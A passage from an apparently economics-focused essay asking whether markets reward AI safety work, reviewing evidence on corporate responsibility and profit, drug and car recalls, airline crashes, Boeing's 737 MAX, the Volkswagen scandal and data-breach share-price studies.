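Even a real correlation may arise because profitable companies can afford to behave well. Hang, Geyer-Klingeberg and Rathgeber tried to separate cause from effect in a 2019 meta-analysis of research on environmental performance. They found that better financial results led to better environmental performance within a year, while better environmental performance led to better financial results over longer periods. If that is right, a company that invests in good conduct would not gain financially for more than a year.

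A company's profits can also influence opinions of its conduct. Orlitzky and colleagues found a stronger link between conduct and financial performance when studies measured conduct by reputation than when they used other measures. People probably give successful companies higher reputation ratings.

A third possibility is that something else raises both responsible conduct and profit. McWilliams and Siegel argued in 2000 that earlier studies had left out research spending, which makes companies more profitable and may also improve their social scores, for example through cleaner products. When they accounted for it, the link between social scores and profit disappeared.

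Berchicci and King (2020), in *Evidence on social and financial performance*, re-examined McWilliams and Siegel's article and five others from the same journal. All six used the same data sources but reached conflicting conclusions. They differed in how they measured profit and conduct, what else they controlled for, and whether they compared companies with each other or with their own past. Berchicci and King ran all 3,200 plausible combinations of these choices on 2,024 companies, using data from between 1991 and 2015. About half gave a significant positive link between conduct and profit. Controlling for research spending did not remove the link, and McWilliams and Siegel's model gave one of the strongest links. The test wasn't an exact repeat, because McWilliams and Siegel recorded only whether a company qualified for a social index, while Berchicci and King used a continuous score.

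Companies with better records were more profitable than other companies, whichever of four scores the researchers used. But when the researchers compared each company with its own past, fewer than 1% of the models gave a positive link, none of them significant, and about 6% gave a significant negative one. So a company that improves its behaviour doesn't visibly become more profitable. This is the pattern to expect if some lasting trait, such as good management, produces both good behaviour and profit.

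Comparing the same company across years doesn't settle whether responsible conduct raises financial performance. A company's responsibility score changes little from one year to the next, which makes any effect hard to detect. Also, in Shapiro's theory, a seller pays to build its reputation first and earns the premium later, so profits should dip in the years when a company is improving.

Disagreement between rating agencies makes it harder to tell whether responsible conduct raises profit. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies in 2022 and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ESG ratings of the same companies. If the agencies are measuring the same thing with random errors, those errors weaken the measured correlation with profit. Correcting for this by dividing by √0.54 would raise a correlation of 0.1 to about 0.14. If they are measuring different things, there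 is no single link to find, and a researcher who tries several ratings has several chances of a publishable result.

A cleaner test would assign responsible conduct to companies at random. A 2015 study by Caroline Flammer approximated this by using close votes on shareholder proposals about social responsibility. A company where a proposal passes with 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it fails with 49%, so later differences between them are likely to come from the proposal. Share prices rose when proposals narrowly passed, and those companies later had better accounting results, with higher sales growth and more productive staff. The gains were smaller at companies that already had good records on social responsibility.

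This is the best evidence that good conduct can raise profits, but it covers a narrow set of cases. Few such proposals came near a majority in those years, and proposals usually reach a vote because managers didn't want to adopt them. So Flammer's result suggests that some managers overlook modest improvements that would pay for themselves. For an AI developer, holding back its best model for three months would be much more expensive.

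### Whether a good record softens bad news

Good conduct could also reduce the financial damage from an incident. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, argues that a reputation for good conduct works like insurance. When something goes wrong, customers, regulators and investors have to guess whether the company was careless or unlucky. If its past good deeds seem sincere, they are more likely to decide it was unlucky and punish it less.

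Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) studied how share prices reacted to lawsuits and regulatory action against companies. Companies that had been active in corporate social responsibility lost less value. Activities aimed at society at large, such as community programmes, reduced the losses, but those aimed at the companies' own trading partners did not.

This finding is some evidence against the view that markets reward companies for treating customers well but give little weight to how they treat anyone else. It is consistent with the pollution studies in the previous section, which found no average reputational penalty for harming outsiders, because investors could ignore the harm itself and still use a company's public record to judge how regulators and juries will treat the company.

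Luo and Bhattacharya (2009), in *The Debate over Doing Good*, found a related effect in ordinary trading. Companies with better social performance had lower firm-specific risk, the part of a share's ups and downs that general market movements don't explain. This means a smaller σ in the formula for risk-adjusted value. But companies that combined good social performance with heavy spending on both advertising and research had higher risk, and the largest AI developers spend heavily on research.

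Klein and Leffler's theory implies the opposite of insurance, because a seller that earns a large premium from buyers' trust has more to lose by betraying it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the incident. A careful developer's record may protect it if its model fails in a way nobody foresaw, but that record makes the news damaging if the developer turns out to have skipped tests it advertised.

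Where the insurance exists, it can weaken the case for safety work. In the invented example from the start, testing cut the chance of an incident from 3% to 1%, and an incident cost the developer $4 billion, so the testing saved an expected $80 million. Suppose goodwill reduces the cost of an incident to $3 billion. If the developer earns that goodwill by testing, its expected loss falls from $120 million to $30 million, and the testing saves $90 million. But if it can earn the same goodwill by giving money to schools, its expected loss falls to $90 million before any testing, and the testing then saves only $60 million.

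### ESG ratings and the release of ChatGPT

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, linked ESG ratings to AI by examining how US shares moved around 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They reasoned that the release made investors think about what AI could earn for companies and what could go wrong, such as data breaches, discrimination lawsuits and false information. They expected companies with poor ESG ratings to look more exposed to those dangers.

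Companies in the bottom fifth of ratings from the agency MSCI before the release had cumulative abnormal returns of −2.9 percentage points from one trading day before it to ten days after, while those in the top fifth gained 1.0. After allowing for industry, size, profitability and other traits, the bottom fifth still did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, while the differences among the better-rated fifths were small. Investors seem to have marked down the worst companies without giving the best ones much of a premium, which fits what Margolis and colleagues found about misdeeds.

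Several further results support the explanation based on AI risk:

- The gap was much wider among the 17% of companies most exposed to AI, judged by their staff's skills, the tasks their staff did and the data they held.
- It came from the social part of the ratings, and scores for privacy and data security were among the strongest predictors.
- Options that pay out if a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies.
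- Analysts did not change their profit forecasts for low-rated companies any differently from those for high-rated ones.

The last two suggest that investors began to demand a higher return for holding the riskier shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. *Why Do ESG Disagree?* (2026), a survey of the research, also concludes that ESG appears to affect financial results mainly through indirect channels such as this one.

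Every company in the sample shares the same event date, so anything else that hit low-rated companies in those two weeks would look like an effect of ChatGPT. On the day of the release, for instance, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and US shares jumped. Two findings make such explanations less likely. The gap was wider among AI-exposed companies, and low-rated companies did worse again when OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, in a dispute that the press linked to safety. In that second test, however, the gap between the bottom and middle fifths was only 0.8 points and just short of statistical significance.

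The returns that followed are harder to interpret. Ceccarelli and Wang calculated that buying the low-rated companies most exposed to AI and betting against the high-rated ones would have earned an investor about 55% over 2023 and 2024. After allowing for standard risk factors, the strategy still earned about 0.08% a day, or roughly 20% a year. They read this as the extra return that investors demand for bearing AI risk.

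The gain is too large to fit that reading well. If investors value a company's steady profits by dividing them by a required return of 8%, raising that return to 8.33% lowers the company's value by 4%, about as much as the gap that opened after ChatGPT's release. An extra third of a point a year is far less than 20 points, so most of the later gain must have come from something else, perhaps good luck or investors realising that they had overreacted. Ceccarelli and Wang put less weight on the size of the gain than on the contrast with companies less exposed to AI, where the same strategy earned no significant extra return. They also note that the group contained only 211 companies.

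Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies in order to look at businesses that use AI, so their study provides no direct evidence about AI developers. It does show that investors may care how well an AI developer's customers manage risk. In Tsoy's model, a developer is paid for safety because its customers bear the cost of accidents and pay more for an AI model that causes fewer.

### What carries over to AI safety work

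The averages in this literature combine different measures of responsible conduct. The measures Rost and Ehrmann found include gifts to charity, environmental reports, places in reputation rankings and the absence of product recalls. Some of this spending aims to win customers, and some of it, such as a donation that gets the chief executive a seat on an opera house's board, mainly benefits managers. A pooled correlation of 0.1 is a poor guide to the financial return on any one kind of conduct, and little of that conduct resembles testing an AI model.

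It can still give a sense of scale. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $100 billion of assets, and return on assets again has a standard deviation of 10 points across companies. Suppose also, generously, that the whole correlation is an effect of conduct. Moving from an average record to one that beats five companies in six would then raise yearly profit by $1.1 billion on Friede's raw correlation of 0.11, or by $350 million on Rost and Ehrmann's corrected 0.035. At a discount rate of 10%, those gains are worth $11 billion and $3.5 billion today, compared with the developer's assumed market value of $1 trillion.

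In Gan's model of the race, a month's delay costs a developer of that value about $27 billion. The reward for an excellent record would cover about 12 days of delay using the raw correlation, or about four using the corrected one. Gan's figure rests on strong assumptions about how much a lead is worth. If it is ten times too high, the reward would cover about four months or almost six weeks, respectively. Typical CSR involves no delay, so the studies can't show whether good conduct earns enough to pay for D as well.

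Safety work is also harder to see than most corporate social responsibility work. Rating agencies disagree even about companies whose pollution, injuries and lawsuits are on public record, and outsiders know much less about how an AI developer tests its models. Reason's *Companies That Do More Harm Also Do More Good* describes a study by Matthew Kotchen and Jon Jungbien Moon of nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years, in which companies that did more harm also did more good. A customer who sees a developer publish a lot of safety research can't tell from that alone whether its products are safer or whether it has more to make up for.

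Some of the benefit may go to rivals. Rost and Ehrmann cite work by Kopel showing that when a responsible company's investment also helps the companies that follow it, the followers can gain the advantage. Much AI safety research has this effect, because when a developer pays to create a better way to test models and publishes it, competitors can use it for free. This spreads safety through the industry, as in Anthropic's "race to the top", but lowers the private return to the developer that goes first.

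McWilliams and Siegel argued in 2001 against expecting a link between conduct and profit, even if some customers pay for good conduct. If responsible companies earned more, others would copy them until the advantage disappeared, and if they earned less, some would stop being responsible. Companies would end up equally profitable whether or not their customers cared about conduct. In AI, a careful developer selling to banks and hospitals might then be as profitable as a less careful one selling to everyone else. The careful developer's customers would get the safety they paid for, but third parties would still be exposed to the other developer's models.

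## What product recalls and accidents cost shareholders

Investors seem to react more to bad news about a company than to good news, so the case for safety work depends heavily on P, the private penalty for an incident. Economists have the best data on P for physical products, because drugs, cars and aircraft have failed often enough to study, on known dates, at listed companies.

### Drug and car recalls

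Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, compared shareholders' losses from recalls with the cost of destroying or repairing the faulty goods. For drugs, they studied 32 recalls between 1974 and 1982, including most of the largest and most dangerous ones. Shareholders lost an average of 6.13% in abnormal returns from four trading days before the news to five days after it. The direct cost, which for most cases they set at the full wholesale value of every recalled unit, averaged 0.53% of the company's market value, or about a twelfth of the loss.

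| Drug recalls | Number | Average abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No story in the *Wall Street Journal*, drug stayed on sale | 14 | −3.76% |
| Story in the *Journal*, drug stayed on sale | 13 | −6.36% |
| Company withdrew the drug indefinitely | 5 | −12.18% |

Some of the gap arises because a company that withdraws a drug loses the drug's future profits and can expect lawsuits. But shareholders lost more than 3% even when a recall involved no press coverage, no withdrawal and trivial direct costs. Jarrell and Peltzman think investors also expected customers to buy less of the company's other products. Large companies lost as high a percentage as small ones, which is consistent with this explanation because a single drug is a smaller part of a large company's business.

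They also tried to check whether the penalty was larger than the harm, but had enough data for only one product. A. H. Robins withdrew the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, in 1974 after some users died. Its shareholders lost about $150 million over two announcements. The withdrawal, the lawsuits up to 1982 and the projected later lawsuits cost less than a third of that, so investors seemed to have penalised the company by more than the harm it caused.

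The projection was badly wrong. Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985, the year the article came out, and a court later set the fund for injured women at $2.475 billion. Discounted back to 1974 at the original calculation's rate of 10% a year, that is roughly $700 million, nearly five times what shareholders lost when the news broke, so investors had at first greatly underestimated the cost.

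The results for cars are weaker. Jarrell and Peltzman studied 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981, and found an average shareholder loss of 1.60% over eleven trading days. Each company had a major recall in about one two-week period in ten, so investors partly expected the news, and the true loss was probably nearer 1.8%. Shareholders lost about $200 per recalled car in 1981 dollars. General Motors disclosed that it spent $33 million on recalls in 1982, or only about $35 a car.

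Two details don't seem to fit the idea that the losses were a penalty for faulty cars, though. The number of cars in a recall had no detectable effect on the loss, and General Motors lost more during its rivals' recalls (1.59%) than during its own (0.97%). These were bad years for American carmakers, and other bad news may have come out in the same weeks. Jarrell and Peltzman rejected this explanation because car shares did much less badly in weeks without a recall. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, re-examined the recalls from 1975 to 1981 with a stricter selection of events and found little evidence that shareholders lost anything. I would trust the drug figures much more than the car figures.

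Studies of other products also disagree. Davidson and Worrell (1992) found that share prices fell after recalls outside the car industry, and fell further when the company had to replace the product or refund buyers than when it could inspect and repair it. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011) found no significant average loss from recalls of medical devices, even though a faulty device can kill. *Security price reactions around product recall announcements* (1986) reports that prices kept reacting for about two months, which would mean that studies using short windows miss part of the penalty. But Jarrell and Peltzman found that almost all of the loss from drug recalls came within two weeks.

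### The penalty for a prompt recall

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied 153 recalls that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced between 1996 and 2007. They compared companies that recalled a product before anyone had reported an injury with those that waited. Market value fell more for the companies that acted early, whatever the product or the size of the company. Chen and colleagues suggest that investors read a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects heavy losses.

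An invented example shows how this affects the incentive to disclose a defect. A company finds a defect that would cost $100 million to repair. If it waits, there is a 50% chance that the defect comes to light, and the company must then pay for the repair plus $200 million in fines and damages. Suppose that, on top of these costs, investors cut the company's market value by $150 million for a prompt recall but by only $50 million for a late one. Recalling now costs $250 million. Waiting has a 50% chance of costing $350 million, an expected cost of $175 million, so the company waits. If investors cut the value by $50 million in both cases, recalling now would cost $150 million and the company would disclose the defect.

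The result may overstate the problem. A late recall follows reports of injuries, so investors may already have marked the shares down before the announcement. Companies may also recall products sooner when the fault is serious. Either would make early recalls look worse for shareholders even if investors did not punish companies for acting early. Customers seem to respond more favourably than investors. Marketing experiments going back to Siomkos and Kurzbard in 1994 generally find that people think better of a company that recalls a product voluntarily.

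Other evidence also suggests that managers dislike being first to announce a recall. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Mukherjee, Ball, Wowak and colleagues studied about 3,100 recalls by six large carmakers between 1966 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters came in clusters, and the share-price penalty for the first recall in a cluster was up to 67% larger than for later ones. A carmaker that knows of a fault therefore has a financial incentive to wait until a rival announces a recall.

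An AI developer that finds a dangerous fault in its model has less to lose by waiting than a carmaker, because outsiders are less likely to find the fault or trace harm back to it. If the chance of exposure in the example falls from 50% to 20%, the expected cost of waiting is only $70 million. The company would then keep quiet even if investors didn't mark down its shares for a prompt recall, because the repair alone costs $100 million.

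### Air crashes

Airlines are the closest precedent for judging whether markets reward safety. Passengers can't judge an airline's maintenance before they board, and serious accidents are rare but widely reported. When the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, critics feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on safety, and economists looked for a market force that would prevent it.

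Insurers pay most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline can't insure against passengers who stay away. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand they would have expected otherwise. They found little or no effect for crashes before deregulation, and only weak signs of one for later crashes. The airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was very small compared with the social cost of the accident.

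*Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, by Moses and Savage, puts the average fall in an airline's share value after a crash at $4.5 million, and the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves little on costs when its planes fly emptier, so most of the lost revenue should be lost profit. The demand estimate is imprecise, though, and some passengers may only have postponed their trips. Both figures are small compared with the harm. Even at $1 million a life, a low value at the time, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society $100 million, about 22 times the fall in share value.

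An average across all crashes can hide a penalty that falls only on airlines at fault. *Crisis in the Cockpit* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) separated crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those due to pilot error, from those that were not. Airlines at fault lost roughly 2% of their market value, while the others had no statistically significant loss. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the loss, leaving the rest to reputation. This is the most encouraging result in the aviation literature for the view that reputation sustains safety work, because only airlines at fault had a detectable loss.

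Aircraft makers lose more than airlines after crashes. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits did not explain the whole loss. An AI developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses is more like the manufacturer than the airline, because a design fault affects every customer at once.

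Others doubt that these share price reactions change companies' behaviour. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found that airline shares moved sharply after accidents, but they attributed this to short-term traders and concluded that the movements give airlines no direct motive to be safer. Ian Savage points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though it is arguably the most important quality they sell. In theory, some airlines should offer more safety than others and charge more for it.

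Flying still became very safe. A penalty of a few million dollars per crash can't explain much of that improvement, so most of the credit probably belongs to regulators, accident investigators, aircraft makers and pilots, whose own lives are at risk.

### When rivals lose too

One company's failure can send customers to its rivals or put them off the whole industry. In the drug recalls that Jarrell and Peltzman studied, rivals lost value. A portfolio of about fifty other drug makers fell by an average of 1.17% in the ten days around a recall. If the company making the recall was three times the size of the average rival, those fifty companies together lost about three times as much as it did, and their loss counts towards H, not P.

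The effect of the Volkswagen emissions scandal is easier to measure because the scandal began with a single announcement. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars, about 11 million of them worldwide, with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened to the other German carmakers. It compared groups of carmakers before and after the scandal and used a statistical model to estimate what buyers would pay for each car. It found that buyers' valuations of the other German makers' cars fell by $2,057 on average, and that those makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal.

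Buyers had apparently treated German engineering as a reputation shared by all the German makers. Companies have less reason to protect a shared reputation, because a careless company bears only part of the loss and careful companies suffer anyway. But careful companies also have a reason to police the others. Jarrell and Peltzman suggested that drug and car makers might gain more from cooperating on product design and inspection than economists had realised.

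One AI developer's failure could hurt the others if customers see it as a fault in AI models generally. A bank may then cut back on all of them, and a developer's good record would protect that developer less. If the bank blames only one company's model, it can switch to another.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus won large orders for its more efficient A320neo. The MAX's new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

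A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. In the second view's terms, the delay cost was large and written into a contract.

The first 737 MAX crash did Boeing's shareholders little lasting harm. The shares fell 6.6% that day but had reached a record high by 1 March 2019. The share price gave Boeing's managers no reason to ground the plane in the four months between the crashes.

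After the second crash, Boeing's shares fell 11% in two trading days, cutting its market value by about $27 billion. The market rose nearly 2% over the same days, so if Boeing's shares normally moved in line with the market, the abnormal return was about −13%, a loss of about $31 billion. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and it did not carry passengers again in the United States until the end of 2020.

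How much of this loss was reputational depends on the window used to measure it. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, mostly compensation to airlines and extra production costs. Subtracting that from the two-day loss leaves about 40% for reputation. By the end of 2019, the shares were about a third below where they would have been had they kept pace with the market, a shortfall of roughly $95 billion. Subtracting the same cost from that shortfall leaves about 80% for reputation. The longer window also includes unrelated problems, such as delays to another Boeing aircraft, and the shorter one closed before anyone knew how long the grounding would last. Neither percentage is very reliable, but the total penalty was clearly very large.

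The loss to Boeing's shareholders was also larger than the most obvious part of the harm, the 346 deaths. US transport officials then valued preventing a death at about $10 million, which puts the loss of life at about $3.5 billion. In the airline studies of the 1980s, shareholders' losses had been a small fraction of the harm. The difference arose mainly because regulators grounded Boeing's best-selling plane, which stopped the company from delivering it. The criminal penalty in Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department was only $244 million.

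Boeing delivered 380 aircraft in 2019, down from 806 the year before, while Airbus delivered 863. But Boeing's customers had limited power to leave. Airbus had sold most of its production for years ahead, and airlines that had trained their pilots on the 737 could not switch cheaply. In June 2019, with the 737 MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 MAX jets.

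Even a penalty of this size did not reliably make Boeing careful. The company fixed the fault that caused the crashes, and MCAS now compares two sensors. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, and blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, capped production of the 737 and increased its inspections.

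One reason may be that shareholders paid most of the penalty for decisions that managers made. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits.

### Whether penalised companies become safer

Studies of many companies are more hopeful than the Boeing case. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls were followed by fewer injuries and fewer recalls in later years, and improvements in reliability explained part of this. Some of the fall in injuries may have come simply from repairing cars that would otherwise have hurt someone, so the effect through reliability is better evidence that companies learned. Thirumalai and Sinha also found signs that makers of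 medical devices learn from earlier recalls, even though those recalls had hardly hurt their shareholders.

Neither result shows that the fall in share price led companies to improve. Engineers may learn from investigating the fault, and regulators watch a company more closely after a large recall. To attribute the improvement to investors, a study would need to show that, after equally serious faults, companies whose shares fell further improved more.

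Haunschild and Rhee (2004) found that American carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from government-ordered ones. Together with Chen and colleagues' result, this counts against the first view, because investors may most heavily penalise the type of recall that improves safety most.

A penalty can also make a company less safe if it was already short of money. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines later had more accidents, and the pattern was strongest among smaller carriers. A struggling AI developer that loses customers after an incident might cut testing before other spending.

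Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) reviewed about four decades of research and found that researchers have treated recalls as bad news about a company, as a result of short-sighted management, and as evidence of learning or a failure to learn. Which interpretation fits a given company probably depends on why the fault occurred.

### What AI lacks

If AI incidents brought penalties like these, much safety work would be profitable. In the earlier example, three more months of testing became profitable once the private penalty passed $9.5 billion, which is just under 1% of the value of a $1 trillion developer. An airline at fault for a crash lost about 2%, and a drug maker about 6%. But the penalties in these industries depend on institutions that AI mostly doesn't have.

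Investors could punish careless airlines and spare unlucky ones because investigators find out why planes crash. The United States has an independent board to do this, and every airliner carries flight recorders. When an AI model gives harmful advice, the cause may lie in its training, the customer's setup or the user's request, and the developer usually holds most of the records. If nobody can establish blame, a careful developer may lose as much as a careless one, and the penalty gives neither much reason to test more.

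Boeing's loss depended on regulators who could ground every MAX, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to withdraw a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the power is new, and investors have no past cases to help them estimate the risk.

A recall also makes a fault public, identifying the product, the hazard and the remedy on a definite date, which is why researchers could study recalls. Even for physical goods, the system is inconsistent. In a separate article on what counts as a recall, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) criticise the number of different terms in use. Ralph Nader, whose grandniece died in the Ethiopian crash, called on Boeing to recall the MAX, but aviation handles such faults through groundings and repair orders instead.

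A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer overnight, while carmakers have to persuade owners to bring their cars in, and for some recalls only about a third do. But the developer can also make the change without telling anyone, so that customers and investors never learn of the fault and can't penalise the company for it. Anyone can learn of a fault in an open-weight model, but the developer can't stop people who have already downloaded the model from using it.

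## What data breaches cost shareholders

Data breaches, in which outsiders obtain personal data that a company should have protected, are the closest software precedent for AI incidents. They are frequent, and much of the harm falls on the people whose data leaked, some of whom never did business with the company. A company can often keep a breach quiet, much as an AI developer can replace a faulty model without telling anyone.

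In an early case, ChoicePoint, an American company that sold information about consumers, let criminals see more than 163,000 people's credit reports and had to pay $15 million in penalties. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) reports that ChoicePoint's shares fell 18% within a few weeks, from $46.01 to $37.64, but were back at their old price a year later.

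### Two decades of estimates

The largest estimated losses come from the years around the internet boom. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches between 1996 and 2001 and found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion, within two days of announcing a breach. Shares in companies that sold security products rose by about 1.4% over the same period, presumably because investors expected other firms to buy more protection.

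Other early studies found no penalty. *The Impact of Virus Attack Announcements on the Market Value of Firms* (Hovav and D'Arcy, 2004) looked at 15 years of virus attacks and concluded that the market generally did not punish the victims. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significantly negative returns, even after sorting breaches by type, company and period.

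Acquisti and colleagues widened the definition of a breach to include lost laptops, careless handling and illegal sales of data as well as hacking. The 79 breaches they studied, from 2000 to early 2006, cost companies 0.41% of their value on the day of the news and 0.58% over two days. By the fifth day the loss had disappeared.

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found in 2011 that shareholders lost less from breaches after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than before them, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues. One explanation is that investors had by then read about many breaches that did the companies no lasting damage.

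The most detailed study covers only hacking and malicious software. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, examined attacks on listed companies between 2005 and 2014 and found an average shareholder loss of 0.76%, or $439 million, over three days. Attacks that exposed personal financial information, such as social security or credit card numbers, cost shareholders 1.12%, or $607 million, while other attacks had no detectable effect. The published version, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021), reports that shareholders lost much more than the attack's out-of-pocket costs, and lost most where sales growth slowed most. Both results are what we would expect if attacks damage a company's reputation.

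In late 2013 hackers took the personal information of almost 70 million customers of the American retailer Target. Its shares fell 2.2% on 19 December, the day it admitted the breach, cutting its market value by $890 million. Its breach expenses later came to $292 million, leaving about two-thirds of the fall attributable to lost business and reputation. Profits before interest and tax fell by $1.59 billion over the following four quarters, but Target was also losing money on its new Canadian shops.

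In *Much Ado about Nothing*, Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019) estimated the average loss at under 0.3%. Apart from a few catastrophic breaches, they found little difference afterwards between breached companies and similar ones that had not been breached.

### Where $309 million and $277 billion come from

The current dispute is about two studies that both cover 2012 to 2022. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) used 776 news reports of attacks on listed US companies. Shares lost 0.15% on the day of the report and 0.30% over three days. Over 11 or 21 days, the loss was indistinguishable from zero.

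The headline figure, an average loss of $309.33 million on the day, is 0.15% of $206 billion, the average company's market value. This calculation is reliable only if large and small companies lose the same percentage on average. If a $400 billion company loses nothing and a $12 billion company loses 0.3%, the average loss is 0.15% and the average value is $206 billion, so the calculation gives $309 million. The actual average loss is $18 million, because the companies lose $0 and $36 million.

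The real sample seems to have this problem. In attacks that prominent news outlets covered, smaller companies lost 0.79% over three days and larger ones lost 0.06%. Acquisti and colleagues had the same problem. They got more than $140 million by multiplying averages, but about $10 million by calculating each company's loss separately. The typical loss in the 2025 study is therefore probably far below $309 million.

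In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, first circulated in 2024, Maréchal and colleagues collected 167 incidents at 73 North American companies from newswire headlines. Shares fell by an average of 0.89% over three days, or 0.74% after adjusting for movements in the market and in similar shares. The researchers put the total loss at $277 billion and the median at $123 million per incident. The mean is about $1.7 billion, more than 13 times the median, so a few very large companies account for most of the total. The researchers then tested whether the average loss could be due to chance.

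### Correcting for volatility and for shares that move together

For a whole sample, researchers divide the average abnormal return by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and the threshold is again about 2. Maréchal and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated the standard error in two ways.

The volatility correction deals with the fact that shares become more erratic on days of bad news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies report attacks and lose 0.8% on average over three days:

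1. In ordinary times, each share's unexplained movement over three days has a standard deviation of 2.6%. The standard error of an average of 100 is 2.6% / √100 = 0.26%, and the t-statistic is −0.8 / 0.26 = −3.1. The loss looks very secure.
2. Around the attacks, though, some companies fall 12% and others rise 8%, and the standard deviation across the 100 is 4.5%.
3. The standard error is therefore 4.5% / √100 = 0.45%, and the t-statistic drops to −1.8.

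In the full version, the researcher first divides each company's abnormal return by its usual variability, so that a few volatile shares don't dominate the average.

The correlation correction allows for shares that move together. If two software companies report breaches on a morning when software shares fall for some other reason, they supply less than two independent pieces of evidence. The researcher enlarges the standard error by

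√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the size of the sample and r is the average correlation between the companies' unexplained returns. Maréchal and colleagues found an r of only 0.012. In a sample of 100, that still gives √(1 + 99 × 0.012) = 1.48, and the t-statistic in the example shrinks from −1.8 to −1.2. The 100 incidents contain about as much information as 46 independent ones.

The real results moved in the same way. The second and third rows cover the 126 incidents at companies that traded throughout the period, with two different methods of estimating the returns:

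| Incidents | Average abnormal return | t, uncorrected | t, corrected for correlation only | t, corrected for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 167 | −0.74% | −1.86 | not reported | −0.70 |
| 126, each company estimated separately | −0.84% | −2.58 | −2.10 | −1.23 |
| 126, all companies estimated jointly | −0.78% | −2.43 | −1.81 | −1.03 |

The study's introduction describes the uncorrected result as significant well below the 1% level, but for the full sample it is not significant even at the 5% level.

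The correlation correction is probably too severe here. Statisticians designed it for events on the same date, and the correlation between shares on one day doesn't affect the results for breaches months apart. If the 126 incidents fell evenly over the 2,219 trading days in the sample, only about 18 of the 7,875 pairs would have overlapping three-day windows. Removing the correction would change the test statistic from −1.23 to between −1.5 and −1.9, depending on whether n counts companies or incidents. That is still smaller than 2 in size, so the volatility correction alone is enough to overturn the result.

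### Whether "not significant" means no loss

The average loss of 0.84% has a t-statistic of −1.23, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.7%. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of 2.2% to a gain of 0.5%, so they don't show that breaches cost shareholders nothing. Returns vary so much that it would take about 700 incidents to reliably detect a true average loss of 0.8%.

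The study of 776 reports has about that many. Its three-day t-statistic of −2.22 is the average return divided by the observed spread in returns across the reports, so it already allows for the extra volatility. Taken at face value, it implies an average loss of between 0.03% and 0.57%. That range may be too narrow, because 584 of the reports were about companies that had been attacked before, and repeated reports on one company are not independent.

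The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. An average loss of about 0.3% fits both, and Richardson and colleagues had already found roughly that figure. A loss of that size is no more than an ordinary day's movement in the share price.

### Which breaches investors punish

A small average could still hide heavy penalties for particular kinds of breach. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali split their sample in several ways:

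| Group | Reports | Average abnormal return over three days | Distinguishable from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National or global news coverage | 547 | −0.41% | Yes |
| Local or minor coverage | 229 | −0.05% | No |
| Company's first attack | 192 | −0.79% | Yes |
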